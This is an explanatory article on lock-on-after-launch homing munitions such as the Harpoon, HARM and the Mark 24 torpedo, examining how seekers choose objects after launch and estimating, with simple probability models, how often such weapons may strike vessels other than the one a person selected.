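# Lock-on-after-launch homing munitions and human selection of targets

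## What is a lock-on-after-launch munition?

A lock-on-after-launch munition is a guided weapon, usually a missile or a torpedo, that is launched before its own sensor has detected the target. It travels towards the place where the crew expects the target to be, switches its sensor on along the way, and homes on an object that the sensor finds there. Navies have had such weapons since the Second World War, and air forces and armies now depend on them too. They figure in the debate over autonomous weapons because the weapon selects the object it will hit after a person has decided what to attack, often minutes later and out of that person's sight.

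The American Harpoon, an anti-ship missile in service since 1977, is a typical example. Suppose the crew of a destroyer learn from a patrol aircraft that an enemy warship is 100 kilometres away, beyond the horizon. They pass its position to the missile and fire. According to *AGM-84 Harpoon*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, the missile then flies to the target location, turns on its radar, locates the target and strikes it without further action by the ship that fired. At the page's speed of 855 kilometres per hour, the flight takes about seven minutes; at a higher speed given by CSIS, a Washington research institute, it takes closer to six. A warship at 30 knots covers five or six kilometres in that time. The missile carries a radar because a weapon that simply flew to the reported position would probably miss.

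### The basic terms

A homing munition finds its target with a seeker, which consists of a sensor and a processor that interprets what the sensor detects and steers the munition. A passive seeker detects only what the target gives off, such as noise, heat or radio emissions. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, one of the earliest homing weapons, had a passive seeker. According to *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), the torpedo ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on two underwater microphones, which steered it towards the sound of a ship's propeller. An active seeker sends out its own signal, usually radar, and follows the echo. The transmitter adds cost and weight, but, as Palumbo (2010) notes in a Johns Hopkins engineering journal, it makes the missile self-sufficient once it has locked on. A semi-active seeker follows the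 reflection of a radar or laser beam that someone else shines on the target.

Lock-on is the moment when the seeker settles on one object and begins to follow it. Until then, the munition is only flying a course.

The acquisition area is the space in which the seeker can detect and accept a target once it switches on. Its size depends partly on the crew's choices. *Boeing (McDonnell Douglas) AGM/RGM/UGM-84 Harpoon*, an entry in an online directory of US missiles, explains that a Harpoon crew can set how far from the expected target position the radar comes on. Switching it on later makes the missile harder to deceive by jamming, but the crew must know the target's location more precisely. If they know only its direction, they can launch along that bearing with the radar on from the start, sweeping 45 degrees to either side of the flight path. Ten kilometres ahead of the missile, that sweep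 is twenty kilometres wide.

The selected target is the individual object, or the specific group of objects, that a person has decided to attack, such as a particular flotilla rather than a general category like "enemy warships". Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are the trained and written ways of using a weapon, including when, where and on what information to fire it. The US Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classes these munitions as semi-autonomous where they rely on TTPs to maximize the likelihood that only selected targets are in the acquisition area when the seeker activates.

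### What the operator knows at launch

Guided weapons differ in what the person firing them can be sure of. Comparing three kinds shows what is distinctive about locking on after launch.

Some weapons, such as satellite-guided bombs, fly to fixed coordinates. The operator knows where the bomb will strike, within a small error, but not what will be there when it arrives. Nothing that moves in or out of the area will change its course. Scharre and Horowitz note that a cruise missile may be in the air for several hours, so the operator decides whether to fire based on the nature of the target and a general estimate of who else is likely to be near it. These weapons suit targets that don't move, such as bridges and bunkers. If the target is a truck and it drives off before impact, the bomb hits the ground where the truck was.

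A weapon that locks on before launch is already tracking an object when the operator fires. The gunner of a Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, sees the tank through the sight and locks the seeker on to it before pulling the trigger. The seeker may still lose the tank in smoke or follow a decoy. But when the gunner decides to fire, the seeker is locked on to the target the gunner chose, and the gunner can check this.

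With lock-on after launch, the operator has no lock to check before firing. Scharre and Horowitz give the example of a fighter pilot shooting at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot has only a radar track, the aircraft's height and speed, its response (or lack of one) to an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer, and a sense of the wider situation. From these the pilot decides that the aircraft is hostile and should be attacked. If the missile locks on before launch, it receives data on that specific aircraft. If it locks on afterwards, it has no targeting data on that aircraft. It flies to a point in space, turns on its seeker and searches for anything that meets its parameters. At launch, the pilot knows where the target was, roughly where it should be when the missile arrives, and what else was recently in that part of the sky.

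Lipton (2023), reporting for the *New York Times*, quotes Scharre comparing homing munitions to an attack dog that police send after a suspect. The comparison suits a weapon that nobody can easily call back, but a police dog has usually been pointed at the suspect before its handler lets go, which is more like lock-on before launch. Scharre and Horowitz compare the Wren to an unguided projectile, because the submarine's crew found a ship and aimed at it, and the seeker only corrected their aim. This comparison is convincing for a torpedo whose microphones came on after 400 metres, but less so for a missile that flies for several minutes before its seeker detects anything, because the scene the crew aimed at may have changed by then.

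In all these cases, the crew has a particular target in mind. Loitering munitions also lock on after launch, but an operator sends one to search an area for any object of a certain class, such as an enemy radar, without knowing which one it will find.

### Fire-and-forget is a different property

"Fire-and-forget" means that the weapon needs no guidance from the operator after launch. "Lock-on after launch" describes when the seeker finds its object. A weapon can have either property without the other, though people often use the terms as if they meant the same thing.

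The Javelin is fire-and-forget and locks on before launch. The laser-guided version of the Hellfire, an anti-tank missile that helicopters carry, can lock on after launch but is not fire-and-forget. *TM 1-1520-238-10*, a US Army manual for the Apache attack helicopter, states that the missile can lock on before or after launch, depending only on when the crew fires the laser. If they fire it after launch, the missile locks on when the laser spot appears on the target. Someone has to keep the spot there, so a person is still pointing at the target while the missile closes on it. SLAM, a land-attack missile derived from the Harpoon, also relied on a person during flight. An operator controlled it over a radio link for the last 60 seconds, using the picture from its infrared seeker.

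The human role shrinks most when a missile has both properties, as does the Longbow, a later version of the Hellfire. CSIS's *AGM-114 Hellfire* records that its designers replaced the laser seeker with a millimetre-wave radar, which made the missile fire-and-forget and let it work in poor weather. Without the laser spot, a person could no longer keep indicating one object to the missile in flight.

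Scharre and Horowitz use "fire and forget" for weapons that nobody can retarget or recall, and Lipton says crews generally cannot recall homing munitions. The newest Harpoons are an exception because they have a two-way data link and an abort option. The US Navy began fielding this version in 2017. The missile can still complete its attack unaided, but its crew may be able to stop it if they learn in time that something is wrong.

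### Why armed forces want it

The most basic reason to lock on after launch is range. A seeker has to fit in the nose of a missile, and it usually detects targets at a much shorter distance than the missile can fly. If it had to lock on before launch, the missile could only be fired at targets within the seeker's range. In a 2003 test, the Israeli company Rafael fired a Python-5 air-to-air missile at a target 15 nautical miles away, and the seeker switched on only when the missile was 5 nautical miles from the target. The US Army's truck-launched Precision Strike Missile is getting a seeker so that it can hit moving ships. *Lockheed tests upgraded Precision Strike Missile designed to strike ships* (Fletcher, 2026) reports a first test flight of more than 200 miles. No seeker small enough to fit in the missile could track a ship from the launcher at that distance, so it has to lock on in flight.

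The launcher's safety also matters. A helicopter that must hold a laser on a tank has to stay where the tank's crew can shoot back. An Army handbook hosted by FAS lists the Apache's ability to fire and immediately drop back behind cover as one of the Longbow's advantages. Ships have a similar problem with radar, because transmitting gives away their position. In April 2021 the destroyer USS *John Finn* fired at a target well beyond its line of sight without using any radar. Other vessels and aircraft, some of them uncrewed, took bearings on a radio signal from the target, and the destroyer's crew worked from the combined picture (*U.S. Warship Strikes Over the Horizon With Help From Unmanned Systems*, The Maritime Executive, 2021). A crew that does not have to guide its missile can also turn to the next threat, which FAS lists as an advantage of the Harpoon.

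Aircraft design is another reason to lock on after launch. Stealth aircraft carry their missiles inside closed bays because anything hanging under a wing reflects radar. A seeker in a closed bay cannot detect the target, so the missile has to leave the bay before it can lock on.

The last reason is that communications fail. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive, says in an interview by Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that Russian jamming kept cutting the radio links Ukrainian pilots used to fly their attack drones. Some Ukrainian weapons can now finish the last kilometre on their own if the link drops, which Horowitz calls an absolute necessity for forces fighting under heavy jamming. This is a reason for homing without an operator's help, but it is a reason for locking on after launch only when the link may fail before the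 pilot has picked out an object for the drone to follow. Range and internal carriage are stronger reasons, because then the seeker cannot detect the target at launch however good communications are.

### An object and a signal

All these advantages come with the same difficulty, which is that a person selects an object, such as a frigate that an aircraft has been tracking since morning, but the seeker accepts a signal that may come from something else. *Active Radar / Milimeter Wave*, an account of radar homing in the trade publication Defense Update, explains that the missile flies to a set location, scans, and homes on the signal expected to be the target, which may be the strongest in the area or one with a characteristic signature. A big merchant ship can return a stronger echo than a frigate. The kind of signal may also change during an attack. *Harpoon Antiship Cruise*, a US Navy training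 text, says that under electronic countermeasures the missile may use passive homing instead of its own radar.

Better sensors and processing narrow the range of signals that a seeker will accept, and they can reject many decoys. But the seeker still responds to a signal that more than one object can produce, so a seeker that accepted only one class of frigate would still accept the intended target's sister ship.

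A weapon can also find exactly the target its operator intended and still carry out an attack the operator would have refused to make. Horowitz gives the example of a missile that homes on radar emissions. A pilot fires it, believing that a certain enemy radar is a lawful target. The seeker turns on and detects a radar, and the missile destroys it. But that radar may be on top of a school or a hospital, and its signal carries no information about the building underneath. Horowitz uses the example to describe what armed forces have accepted since the 1980s, not to argue against such missiles, which he considers far better than the area bombing that came before them.

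Nothing in the weapon guarantees that it will hit the object somebody chose. What it hits depends on what is in the acquisition area when the seeker switches on. If the selected ship is there and nothing else in the area would pass the seeker's test, the missile will lock on to that ship or to nothing. If the area holds no acceptable object, an early-model Harpoon destroys itself. If the area holds both the selected ship and a ferry with a similar echo, the missile may lock on to either. If the selected ship has left and the ferry is still there, the missile can lock on only to the ferry. The crew have to rule out these last two cases before they fire, using information that grows older throughout the flight. This is why Scharre and Horowitz want anyone judging such a weapon to examine the procedures for its use as well as its technical specifications.

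## How does the munition find its target after launch?

In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes the fixed series of steps that a lock-on-after-launch munition follows. It flies to the area where the target should be, finds and classifies objects there using its own sensors, then picks one and attacks it without further help from anyone. This summary is accurate but incomplete, because people shape each step beforehand through the settings that the crew enter and the rules that engineers build into the seeker.

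### One attack, step by step

A Harpoon crew first enters the enemy ship's expected position and the distance at which the missile's radar will turn on. On ships with a later fire-control system, the crew can also enter several turning points to send the missile along an indirect path. *Boeing (McDonnell Douglas) AGM/RGM/UGM-84 Harpoon* explains that this conceals the launching ship's position. The indirect path also lengthens the flight, which gives the target more time to move.

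Long before launch, engineers make another choice when they write the target profile, the set of stored characteristics that the weapon compares with what its sensor detects. The crew may have little say in it. Early versions of the HARM, an American missile that homes on radars, are an extreme case. Technicians at a maintenance depot had to tune each seeker to the radars that pilots were likely to meet, and every base or ship kept a stock of differently tuned seeker heads. The pilot could choose only among radars that the technicians had tuned the seeker to accept.

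After launch, the Harpoon flies towards the ship's expected position by inertial navigation, working out its course from onboard measurements of its own movements. It flies this course whether or not the ship is there. The original Harpoon had a simpler system, less accurate than full inertial navigation but good enough for the distances involved. Later models add satellite navigation, which brings the missile closer to the point the crew entered but does not make that point a better estimate of where the ship will be.

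At the preset distance, the radar turns on without a signal from the crew and sweeps the sea ahead. People have decided in advance when and where the search begins and how wide it is, but what the radar detects depends on which ships are there.

A detection is only a signal that stands out from the background, so the seeker tests it before accepting it. The simplest test is whether the signal is strong enough. In a more elaborate test that Work describes, software compares an object's characteristics with a library of approved targets, and the weapon does not attack anything missing from the library. He is writing about weapons that search an area for a class of target, but a missile fired at one particular ship can use the same kind of test. An object passes if it resembles something in the library, so the crew's choice of one frigate over its sister ship affects the result only by determining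 where the missile looks.

If several objects pass, the seeker follows one of them according to a rule its designers wrote. People on the scene control this step least, sometimes by choice. For example, the CBU-105, an American bomb that US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, releases 40 small submunitions over a group of armoured vehicles that a person has picked, and each submunition finds a vehicle within that group.

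Once the seeker has locked on, most modern missiles steer by a principle that sailors use to recognise a coming collision. If another ship gets closer but its direction from you stays the same, you will collide. The missile therefore turns whenever the direction to the target changes, so it flies towards a point ahead of the target instead of chasing it from behind. The steering works just as well if the seeker has locked on to the wrong target.

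### An early example: the Mark 24 torpedo

The Mark 24, nicknamed Fido, performed nearly all of these steps in 1943 using vacuum tubes and a lead-acid battery. Work calls it the first mass-produced American weapon with autonomous functions in its attack. Allied aircraft dropped it into the sea to sink submerged German submarines. The Navy called it a mine to conceal what it could do.

The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* explains how the torpedo steered by sound. Four hydrophones, or underwater microphones, sat around its middle, on the left, right, top and bottom. The torpedo's body blocked some of the sound, so a submarine to the left produced a stronger signal in the left hydrophone than in the right one. A circuit subtracted one signal from the other and moved the rudder to turn the torpedo towards the stronger sound. A second circuit used the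 top and bottom hydrophones in the same way to steer it up or down.

The aircraft's crew chose where to drop the torpedo. After entering the water, it circled at a preset depth until its hydrophones picked up a sufficiently strong sound, then homed in on it. The circuit could not distinguish a German propeller from a British one. To protect friendly ships, the designers made the torpedo stop homing and return to its search depth if it rose above a certain depth. This crude but sensible solution used depth as a substitute for identity. It spared every ship on the surface, including any surfaced German submarine, but would not have protected a friendly submarine below that depth.

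As a further precaution during the war, Allied aircraft did not drop homing torpedoes when working with surface ships that were hunting submarines. Even so, one of these torpedoes chased the British aircraft carrier HMS *Biter*.

A US Navy study of August 1946 counted 204 launches of the torpedo against submarines, with 37 submarines sunk and 18 damaged. By the study's figures, about 18 per cent of the torpedoes led to a sinking, roughly twice the rate for depth charges dropped from aircraft.

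The Mark 27, a version that submarines fired at the ships hunting them, had a floor instead of a ceiling so that it could not dive and attack the submarine that had launched it.

### What each kind of seeker cannot tell apart

Sound is one of five things that homing weapons commonly follow. Each leaves a different sort of confusion open.

| What the seeker follows | Where the signal comes from | What it may fail to tell apart |
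|---|---|---|
| Sound | Propeller noise, or echoes of the torpedo's own sonar | Two vessels that make similar noise; a hull and some other source of echoes |
| Radar echoes | Reflections of the missile's own radar | A warship and a merchant ship with a similar echo |
| Radar emissions | The target's own radar | Two radars of the same type; a radar in a field and one on a hospital roof |
| Heat | Engines, exhaust and other warm surfaces | Friendly, enemy and civilian aircraft with similar engines |
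| Images | The target's shape and contrast, in visible light or infrared | Two vehicles of the same model, whoever is inside |

Much of a seeker's work is rejecting things that aren't targets, as active sonar shows. A torpedo that sends out sound pulses gets echoes from the seabed, the surface and irregularities in the water, as well as from hulls. The Naval Submarine League describes the unwanted echoes as effectively false targets, and says an active torpedo would often home on them if it had no special features to prevent this. Because these echoes die away quickly, designers in the 1940s made the receiver ignore the first moments after each pulse and then become more sensitive as time passed.

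The detail a radar can resolve depends partly on the size of its antenna, and a radar seeker's antenna has to fit in the missile's nose. Small radar seekers are therefore best suited to large targets that stand out clearly, such as ships and big aircraft. A column of tanks beside a row of farm buildings is much harder for them to pick out than a ship on the open sea.

An infrared seeker can follow a hot spot or form a picture. The Sidewinder, an American air-to-air missile first used in combat in 1958, follows the heat of an aircraft. Heat helps it locate an engine but is a poor guide to whose engine it is. A seeker that forms a picture has more information. The simplest kind follows a high-contrast patch that an operator has pointed out, usually with lock-on before launch. A more capable kind compares its infrared picture with a stored image of the target. In 2002 the US Navy received a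 version of the SLAM-ER, an improved SLAM, that can be launched in the general direction of its target and then uses this comparison to select it.

Of these methods, matching a stored image of a particular place comes closest to directing the seeker to the target the crew chose. A particular bridge looks different from other bridges and does not move. The method helps much less with a truck, because thousands of identical trucks exist and any of them could be parked in the same place. Machine learning lets seekers recognise types of object in unfamiliar scenes, but it does not identify which object of that type the crew chose. A matching image of a building also does not show who has gone inside since the reference image was taken.

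### How HARM homes on a radar

The High-Speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM) is designed to destroy the radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles. "Radiation" here means radio energy. Air Combat Command's *AGM-88 HARM* (2022), a US Air Force fact sheet, says that the missile homes passively on the radars' emissions through a fixed antenna in its nose.

Parsch (2002) describes the missile's three modes in *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. In the pre-briefed mode, the crew already know of a radar and fire from far away, before the seeker can lock on. The missile flies towards the site and homes in on the radar if it detects the signal on the way, which makes this a clear case of lock-on after launch. In the target-of-opportunity mode, the seeker detects a radar while the missile is still attached to the aircraft. The crew can therefore check the signal before launch, and they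 fire if they identify it as a threat.

The self-protect mode also reduces the human role, but before launch, when a machine does much of the target selection. The aircraft's warning receiver detects enemy radars, and an onboard computer selects one to attack, passes the data to the missile and launches it. The crew can use the same missile in all three modes, so knowing that a weapon can lock on after launch is not enough to tell how much of the choice a person made.

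According to the Federation of American Scientists, HARM can also pick out a single target from several emitters. This is a safeguard against hitting the wrong radar when the emitters are of different types, such as an airport radar near an anti-aircraft battery, but a weaker one when two batteries of the same model are transmitting and the crew selected only one.

A later model, the AGM-88E, also carries its own radar for the last part of the flight, with software that recognises targets. According to Parsch, this lets it strike other parts of the site, such as the control vehicle, as well as the emitter. The missile no longer depends on a signal that the enemy can switch off. However, its own radar can also guide it to objects that are not transmitting, so people have to consider what else is near the enemy radar.

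### If the seeker finds nothing or loses its target

A seeker may never find an acceptable object, or it may lock on to one and then lose it. Designers have to decide in advance what the munition will do in each case, and they use three main approaches.

The most cautious option is self-destruction. In its pre-briefed mode, HARM destroys itself if the enemy switches off the radar before the seeker has locked on. Parsch explains that this is meant to keep a missile that is no longer guided from causing friendly casualties. Early Harpoons also destroy themselves. The attack fails, but the missile does not look for another target.

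The second answer is for the missile to fly on to a stored position. Once HARM has locked on, its inertial system stores the rough location of the signal. If the radar goes silent, the missile continues towards that place, though less accurately. According to Parsch, this often ruled out using HARM in the 1999 Kosovo war against air defence radars placed near schools and hospitals, because a missile that lost the signal might stray into those buildings. Engineers in the United States, Germany and Italy worked on a version with satellite navigation that would stay within a narrow path towards the last known position. The United States cancelled its model before production, but later versions of the missile included satellite navigation.

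One of these versions also lets people mark places that the missile must avoid. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reports that the upgrade keeps HARM out of "zones of exclusion" planned before the flight, even if the target switches off or a decoy switches on. In one test, an F-16 fired the missile at a target while another emitter was transmitting inside such a zone, and the missile did not divert toward it. These zones let the crew put more of what they know into the weapon than a signal test can. But they protect only the places that someone marked, and a missile flying to a stored position will hit whatever is there, even if a mobile radar has driven away and something else has taken its place.

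A munition can also search again if it finds no target or misses. Some later Harpoon missiles fly a cloverleaf pattern if their radar finds nothing at first, and continue until they find a target or run out of fuel. The Royal Australian Navy's Mark 48 heavy torpedo can turn round and attack several more times if it misses.

A renewed search makes a hit more likely, but the weapon may then encounter a different situation from the one in which the crew made their decision. If the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, an American weapon of the 1980s that never saw combat, found nothing on arrival, it began a search pattern covering everywhere the target ship could have reached at full speed since launch. That area grows with the square of the time. A ship travelling at 30 knots could be anywhere within an area of about 270 square kilometres after ten minutes, and about 2,400 after half an hour. A missile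 that searches all of it may find several ships that nobody considered at launch.

Work counts the Tomahawk version as an autonomous weapon because it belongs to a class that searches an area for targets whose position is uncertain. In this respect it differs little from an ordinary homing missile, since a Harpoon flying its cloverleaf pattern also searches an area for a ship it has not found.

### What a data link can change

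A data link connects the munition to a person or another machine by radio or, for some torpedoes, by wire. It can send the munition a newer target position, let an operator redirect or abort the attack, and send back what the seeker detects.

In air combat, the fighter that fired the missile commonly keeps tracking the enemy aircraft and sends the missile updated positions until the missile's own radar takes over. Without these updates, the missile may reach the predicted point after the enemy has turned away. Another aircraft with a suitable radar can sometimes send the updates instead. If the fighter has to turn and escape before the missile's radar comes on, and no other aircraft can take over, the missile must rely on the last prediction it received.

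Updates improve the placement of the acquisition area, but people can see what the seeker has locked on to only if the link also carries information back. The SLAM-ER's link does this by sending the seeker's infrared picture to an operator. The version that can match images and select a target by itself keeps this link, and the operator can take control at any time. This restores much of the check that a gunner has with lock-on before launch, if someone is watching and has time to react.

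The newest Harpoons have a link, which was added forty years after the missile entered service. The US Navy had earlier planned a two-way link for a version called Block III, but cancelled that version in April 2009 because of delays and cost overruns. NAVAIR's *Harpoon*, a page from the Navy's aviation command, lists in-flight updates, better target selectivity and the option to abort among the link's benefits. According to the page, the new Harpoon would be one of only two air-to-ground weapons in the Navy with a network connection.

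One reason for this is cost, and another is that a data link can fail or be attacked. Work makes both points about LOCAAS, a small American munition that could search a large area for missile launchers. Defence officials thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially on long searches. A data link could have allowed human input, but it would have raised the price and created new vulnerabilities. The United States never fielded the weapon.

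Some attacks are also too quick, or involve too many munitions, for a person to approve each hit. Work points out that the submunitions of a CBU-105 strike within seconds of their release, and that approving each attack separately would take 40 operators for a single bomb. His example is a strong argument against requiring a person to approve every hit, but it doesn't apply to a single anti-ship missile that flies for several minutes. One operator could watch such a missile if the armed forces paid for a link and the link survived jamming. Even then, an abort option is useful only if the operator learns of a reason to use it. An operator who receives no picture from the seeker needs another source, such as a patrol aircraft that still has the target area in view.

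## How likely is it that something else is in the acquisition area?

If a missile sends nothing back after launch, its crew have to judge the risk that something else is in the acquisition area before they fire. That risk depends on the error in the target's reported position, the age of the report, the target's speed, the size of the area the seeker searches, and the number of similar objects per square kilometre. Simple arithmetic with these five quantities shows how quickly the risk can rise.

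### How far the target may have moved

Suppose a patrol aircraft reports a ship's position with an error of up to r0, and the ship can travel at speeds up to v. After a time t, the ship can be anywhere in a circle of radius about r = r0 + vt around the reported position. CIMSEC (2024), a maritime security think tank, calls this circle the area of uncertainty. The time t includes the age of the report when the crew fire and the missile's flight time.

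The size of r0 depends on the method used to find the target. According to the National Academies' *Weapons*, an appendix to a 2000 study of naval networks, good imagery can place a target to within a metre, while a fix from intercepted signals or radar bearings may only narrow its position to an ellipse one or two kilometres long. Cuccias, a former naval officer writing for the U.S. Naval Institute (1985), considered a much worse case, an enemy ship 1,000 miles away with an initial error of 100 miles. He used the same formula, setting the search radius at 100 miles plus the ship's speed multiplied by the delay. But his 100 miles was a "circular error probable", a radius that contains the true position only half the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, doubling that radius raises the chance of including the ship to about 94 per cent but quadruples the area.

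The target's movement soon matters more than the initial error. A ship at 15 metres per second, or about 29 knots, covers a kilometre in just over a minute. In a National Academies example on land, a vehicle at 40 kilometres per hour moves about a kilometre in the minute and a half that a missile needs to fly 30 kilometres. Once r0 is small compared with the distance the target could have moved, doubling the delay quadruples the area.

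The formula describes the worst case. If the crew know the ship's course, they can predict its position. A freighter on a regular route will probably be close to the predicted position, but a warship may not be if its captain suspects that someone is tracking it.

### The chance that nothing else is there

The acquisition area has to cover the whole circle to be sure of including the ship. The simplest way to estimate what else it will include is to use a Poisson model, which assumes that other vessels lie at random across the sea with an average density λ. Divide an area A into a large number n of tiny cells. Each cell has a chance λA/n of holding a vessel, so the chance that every cell is empty is (1 − λA/n)^n. As the cells get smaller, this approaches e^(−λA).

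The table applies it to a ship moving at 15 metres per second whose reported position was exact (r0 = 0), with one other vessel per 500 square kilometres. The last column assumes that the seeker rejects 90 per cent of other vessels, each independently, which has the same effect as reducing their density to a tenth.

| Delay | Radius | Area | Chance of no other vessel | Chance of no other vessel that the seeker would accept |
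|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.9 km | 2.5 sq km | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 10 minutes | 9 km | 254 sq km | 60% | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 27 km | 2,290 sq km | 1% | 63% |

An error in the reported position matters most when the delay is short. If r0 is one kilometre instead of zero, the one-minute area more than quadruples, while the ten-minute area grows by less than a quarter.

One vessel per 500 square kilometres is a realistic figure for a busy sea if only ships under way are counted. Hütten (2025), in *Maritime Activities Observed Through Open-Access Positioning Data*, used the position signals that ships broadcast to count vessels in and around the Baltic. He found an average of 774 moving vessels in about 440,000 square kilometres, or one per 570. At that density, the ten-minute chance of no other vessel is 64 per cent. He also counted 3,287 stationary vessels, and including them raises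 the density to one per 108 square kilometres and lowers the chance to about 10 per cent. Many of the stationary vessels were in port, so the 64 per cent figure is more relevant to the open ocean, for which, FAS notes, the Harpoon was designed.

Both of Hütten's densities are probably too low. He left out vessels with the weaker transmitters that small craft carry voluntarily, which made up about 30 per cent of tracked vessels over a year, and he estimates that 21 per cent of vessels in the Baltic send no signal. Elsewhere the untracked share is larger. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo and colleagues, 2024) compared satellite images with tracking data and found that 72 to 76 per cent of the world's industrial fishing vessels are not publicly tracked. A crew who rely on public tracking data to check that an area is empty will miss most of these vessels.

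A missile may still hit the selected ship when another vessel is in the area, because the seeker may come across the selected ship first. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) calculates the probability of this for a munition looking for one target among randomly placed objects that could fool it. The false-target attack rate, α, is the density of such objects multiplied by the chance that the munition attacks one when it meets it. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, A, the probability that the munition reaches it before attacking something else is (1 − e^(−αA))/(αA).

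If the seeker accepts every vessel, his formula gives a 78 per cent chance after ten minutes that the missile reaches the selected ship and a 22 per cent chance that it attacks another one. After thirty minutes the odds are reversed. The result is the same if the seeker detects all the vessels at once and picks one at random, so the odds don't depend much on how the seeker searches. If the seeker rejects 90 per cent of the other vessels, the chance of hitting the wrong ship after ten minutes falls to between 2 and 3 per cent.

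### The cost of a smaller area

The crew can shrink the seeker's search area so that it includes fewer bystanders, but the selected ship may then be outside it. The next table again assumes a ten-minute delay and a seeker that attacks the first vessel it meets. It also assumes that the selected ship is equally likely to be anywhere in the nine-kilometre circle. The figures are calculated from the two formulas above.

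| Area searched | Hits the selected ship | Hits another vessel | Hits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole circle (9 km radius) | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Half the area (6.4 km radius) | 44% | 17% | 39% |
| A quarter of the area (4.5 km radius) | 23% | 10% | 66% |

Searching a quarter of the area halves the danger to other vessels on a single shot, but cuts the chance of hitting the selected ship by 70 per cent. The danger falls more slowly because, when the selected ship is outside the area, the missile can attack only the other vessels inside it. If the crew keep firing until they hit the selected ship, each time on a ten-minute-old position, the smaller area is more dangerous for other vessels. Per hundred hits on selected ships, the missiles would hit about 28 other vessels with the full area and about 45 with the smallest.

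These figures somewhat overstate the disadvantage of a smaller acquisition area, since a ship is usually more likely to be near its predicted position than at the edge of the circle. Even so, a more recent position report is better than a smaller area because it shrinks the circle, which reduces both kinds of failure. Procedures for getting recent reports matter more than the seeker's settings.

The opposite choice is to search a very large area, as a Harpoon does when the crew launching it know only the target's bearing. If its radar sweeps a strip 20 kilometres wide over 50 kilometres of flight, the strip will contain two other vessels on average at the density used here, and there is a 14 per cent chance that it will contain none.

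Engineers face a similar choice when they decide how closely a signal must match the target profile. *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, a US Air Force thesis (Rosario, 2007), treats the chance of attacking the target and the chance of attacking a false one as both depending on a single setting. A strict threshold rejects more bystanders, but it also makes the seeker more likely to reject the selected ship, and the missile may then go on to find a wrong one.

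### How much a better seeker helps

The US National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) estimates how often a weapon would need a new position report to find a moving target 90 per cent of the time among randomly placed "false contacts", real objects that a sensor could mistake for the target. The estimate assumes that the weapon begins its search at the target's predicted position and works outwards, and that the target manoeuvres to make tracking as hard as possible.

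If a target is moving at 40 knots and other objects are about 900 metres apart, a weapon with a simple seeker needs a report every 30 seconds. Each report must be accurate to about 150 metres and reach the weapon within 2.5 seconds. The 30-second interval makes intuitive sense because the target moves about 620 metres in that time, less than the typical distance to the next object. An aircraft with a more capable sensor, able to reject 80 per cent of false contacts, needs a report only every 75 seconds. An anti-ship missile without a data link gets no reports after launch, so it is suitable only where other objects are much farther apart.

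The committee also found that a slight ability to recognise the target hardly helps. The seeker has to reject 60 or 70 per cent of false contacts before the need for fresh reports falls noticeably. Much of the reason is that the distance between contacts grows more slowly than their density falls. Rejecting half of the false contacts halves their density but increases the average distance between those that remain by only about 40 per cent. Rejecting 90 per cent roughly triples the distance.

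Vehicles in a military convoy may be only about 45 metres apart. The committee concluded that attacking one particular vehicle in a convoy would require either much more accurate targeting or effective automatic recognition. It was concerned mainly with whether the weapon would hit its target. A 10 per cent failure rate that is tolerable by that standard may be unacceptable if the objects mistaken for targets are buses.

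### Ships and vehicles are not scattered at random

Real traffic follows routes. *Deep Learning Methods for Vessel Trajectory Prediction based on Recurrent Neural Networks (2021)*, which maps ship movements in Danish waters, attributes the ships' regular paths to traffic rules and the wish to save fuel. Vehicles on land keep mostly to roads. Jacques points out that a munition looking for a missile launcher in the desert will make far fewer false attacks than one with the same seeker looking for a command van near a highway intersection.

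Clustering makes most of the sea emptier than the average density suggests, but the selected ship often uses the same lanes, straits and harbours as other vessels. Suppose that all the traffic in the worked example keeps to lanes covering a tenth of the sea. The density in the lanes is then one vessel per 50 square kilometres, and the rest of the water is empty. If the ten-minute circle lies entirely within a lane, the chance that it holds no other vessel falls from 60 per cent to less than 1 per cent. In the port area of Gothenburg, where Hütten found almost two vessels per square kilometre, that chance is below 1 per cent even with a one-minute delay.

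An average can also hide wide variation in a sensor's performance. *Distribution Bounds on the Conditional ROC in a Poisson Field of Interferers (2025)* models a network of radars in general, not missile seekers, that interfere with one another at random. The mean false-alarm probability was 0.29, but it was about 0.005 for the best-placed fifth of the radars and 0.6 or more for the worst-placed fifth. A crew fires from one particular place, so a seeker's average error rate may be a poor guide to the risk of error on that shot.

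A battle can also attract bystanders. Cuccias lists the claim that other shipping "shouldn't be there" among the evasive answers he heard to questions about long-range targeting. He recounts that in 1941 the US Coast Guard cutter *Northland*, searching for survivors of torpedoed ships, came within six miles of the battle in which the Royal Navy sank the *Bismarck*. British gunners mistook her for a German escort and aimed at her, and she was identified only at the last moment.

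Warships usually sail with other warships, which helps explain the results of a 1980s simulation of the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2*, a blog history that draws on a book by the naval analyst Norman Friedman, reports that of 139 missiles fired, 17 hit the selected target, 53 hit other enemy ships and 8 hit neutral ships. The other 61 apparently hit nothing. The Navy wanted 90 per cent to hit the selected target, but only 12 per cent did.

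If the commander had selected one ship, all 53 hits on other enemy ships were errors, but if the commander had selected the whole enemy formation, many of them were hits on selected targets. The eight hits on neutral ships were errors in either case, and they made up about a tenth of all hits. That proportion depends on how much neutral shipping the simulation included, so it can't be applied to other seas.

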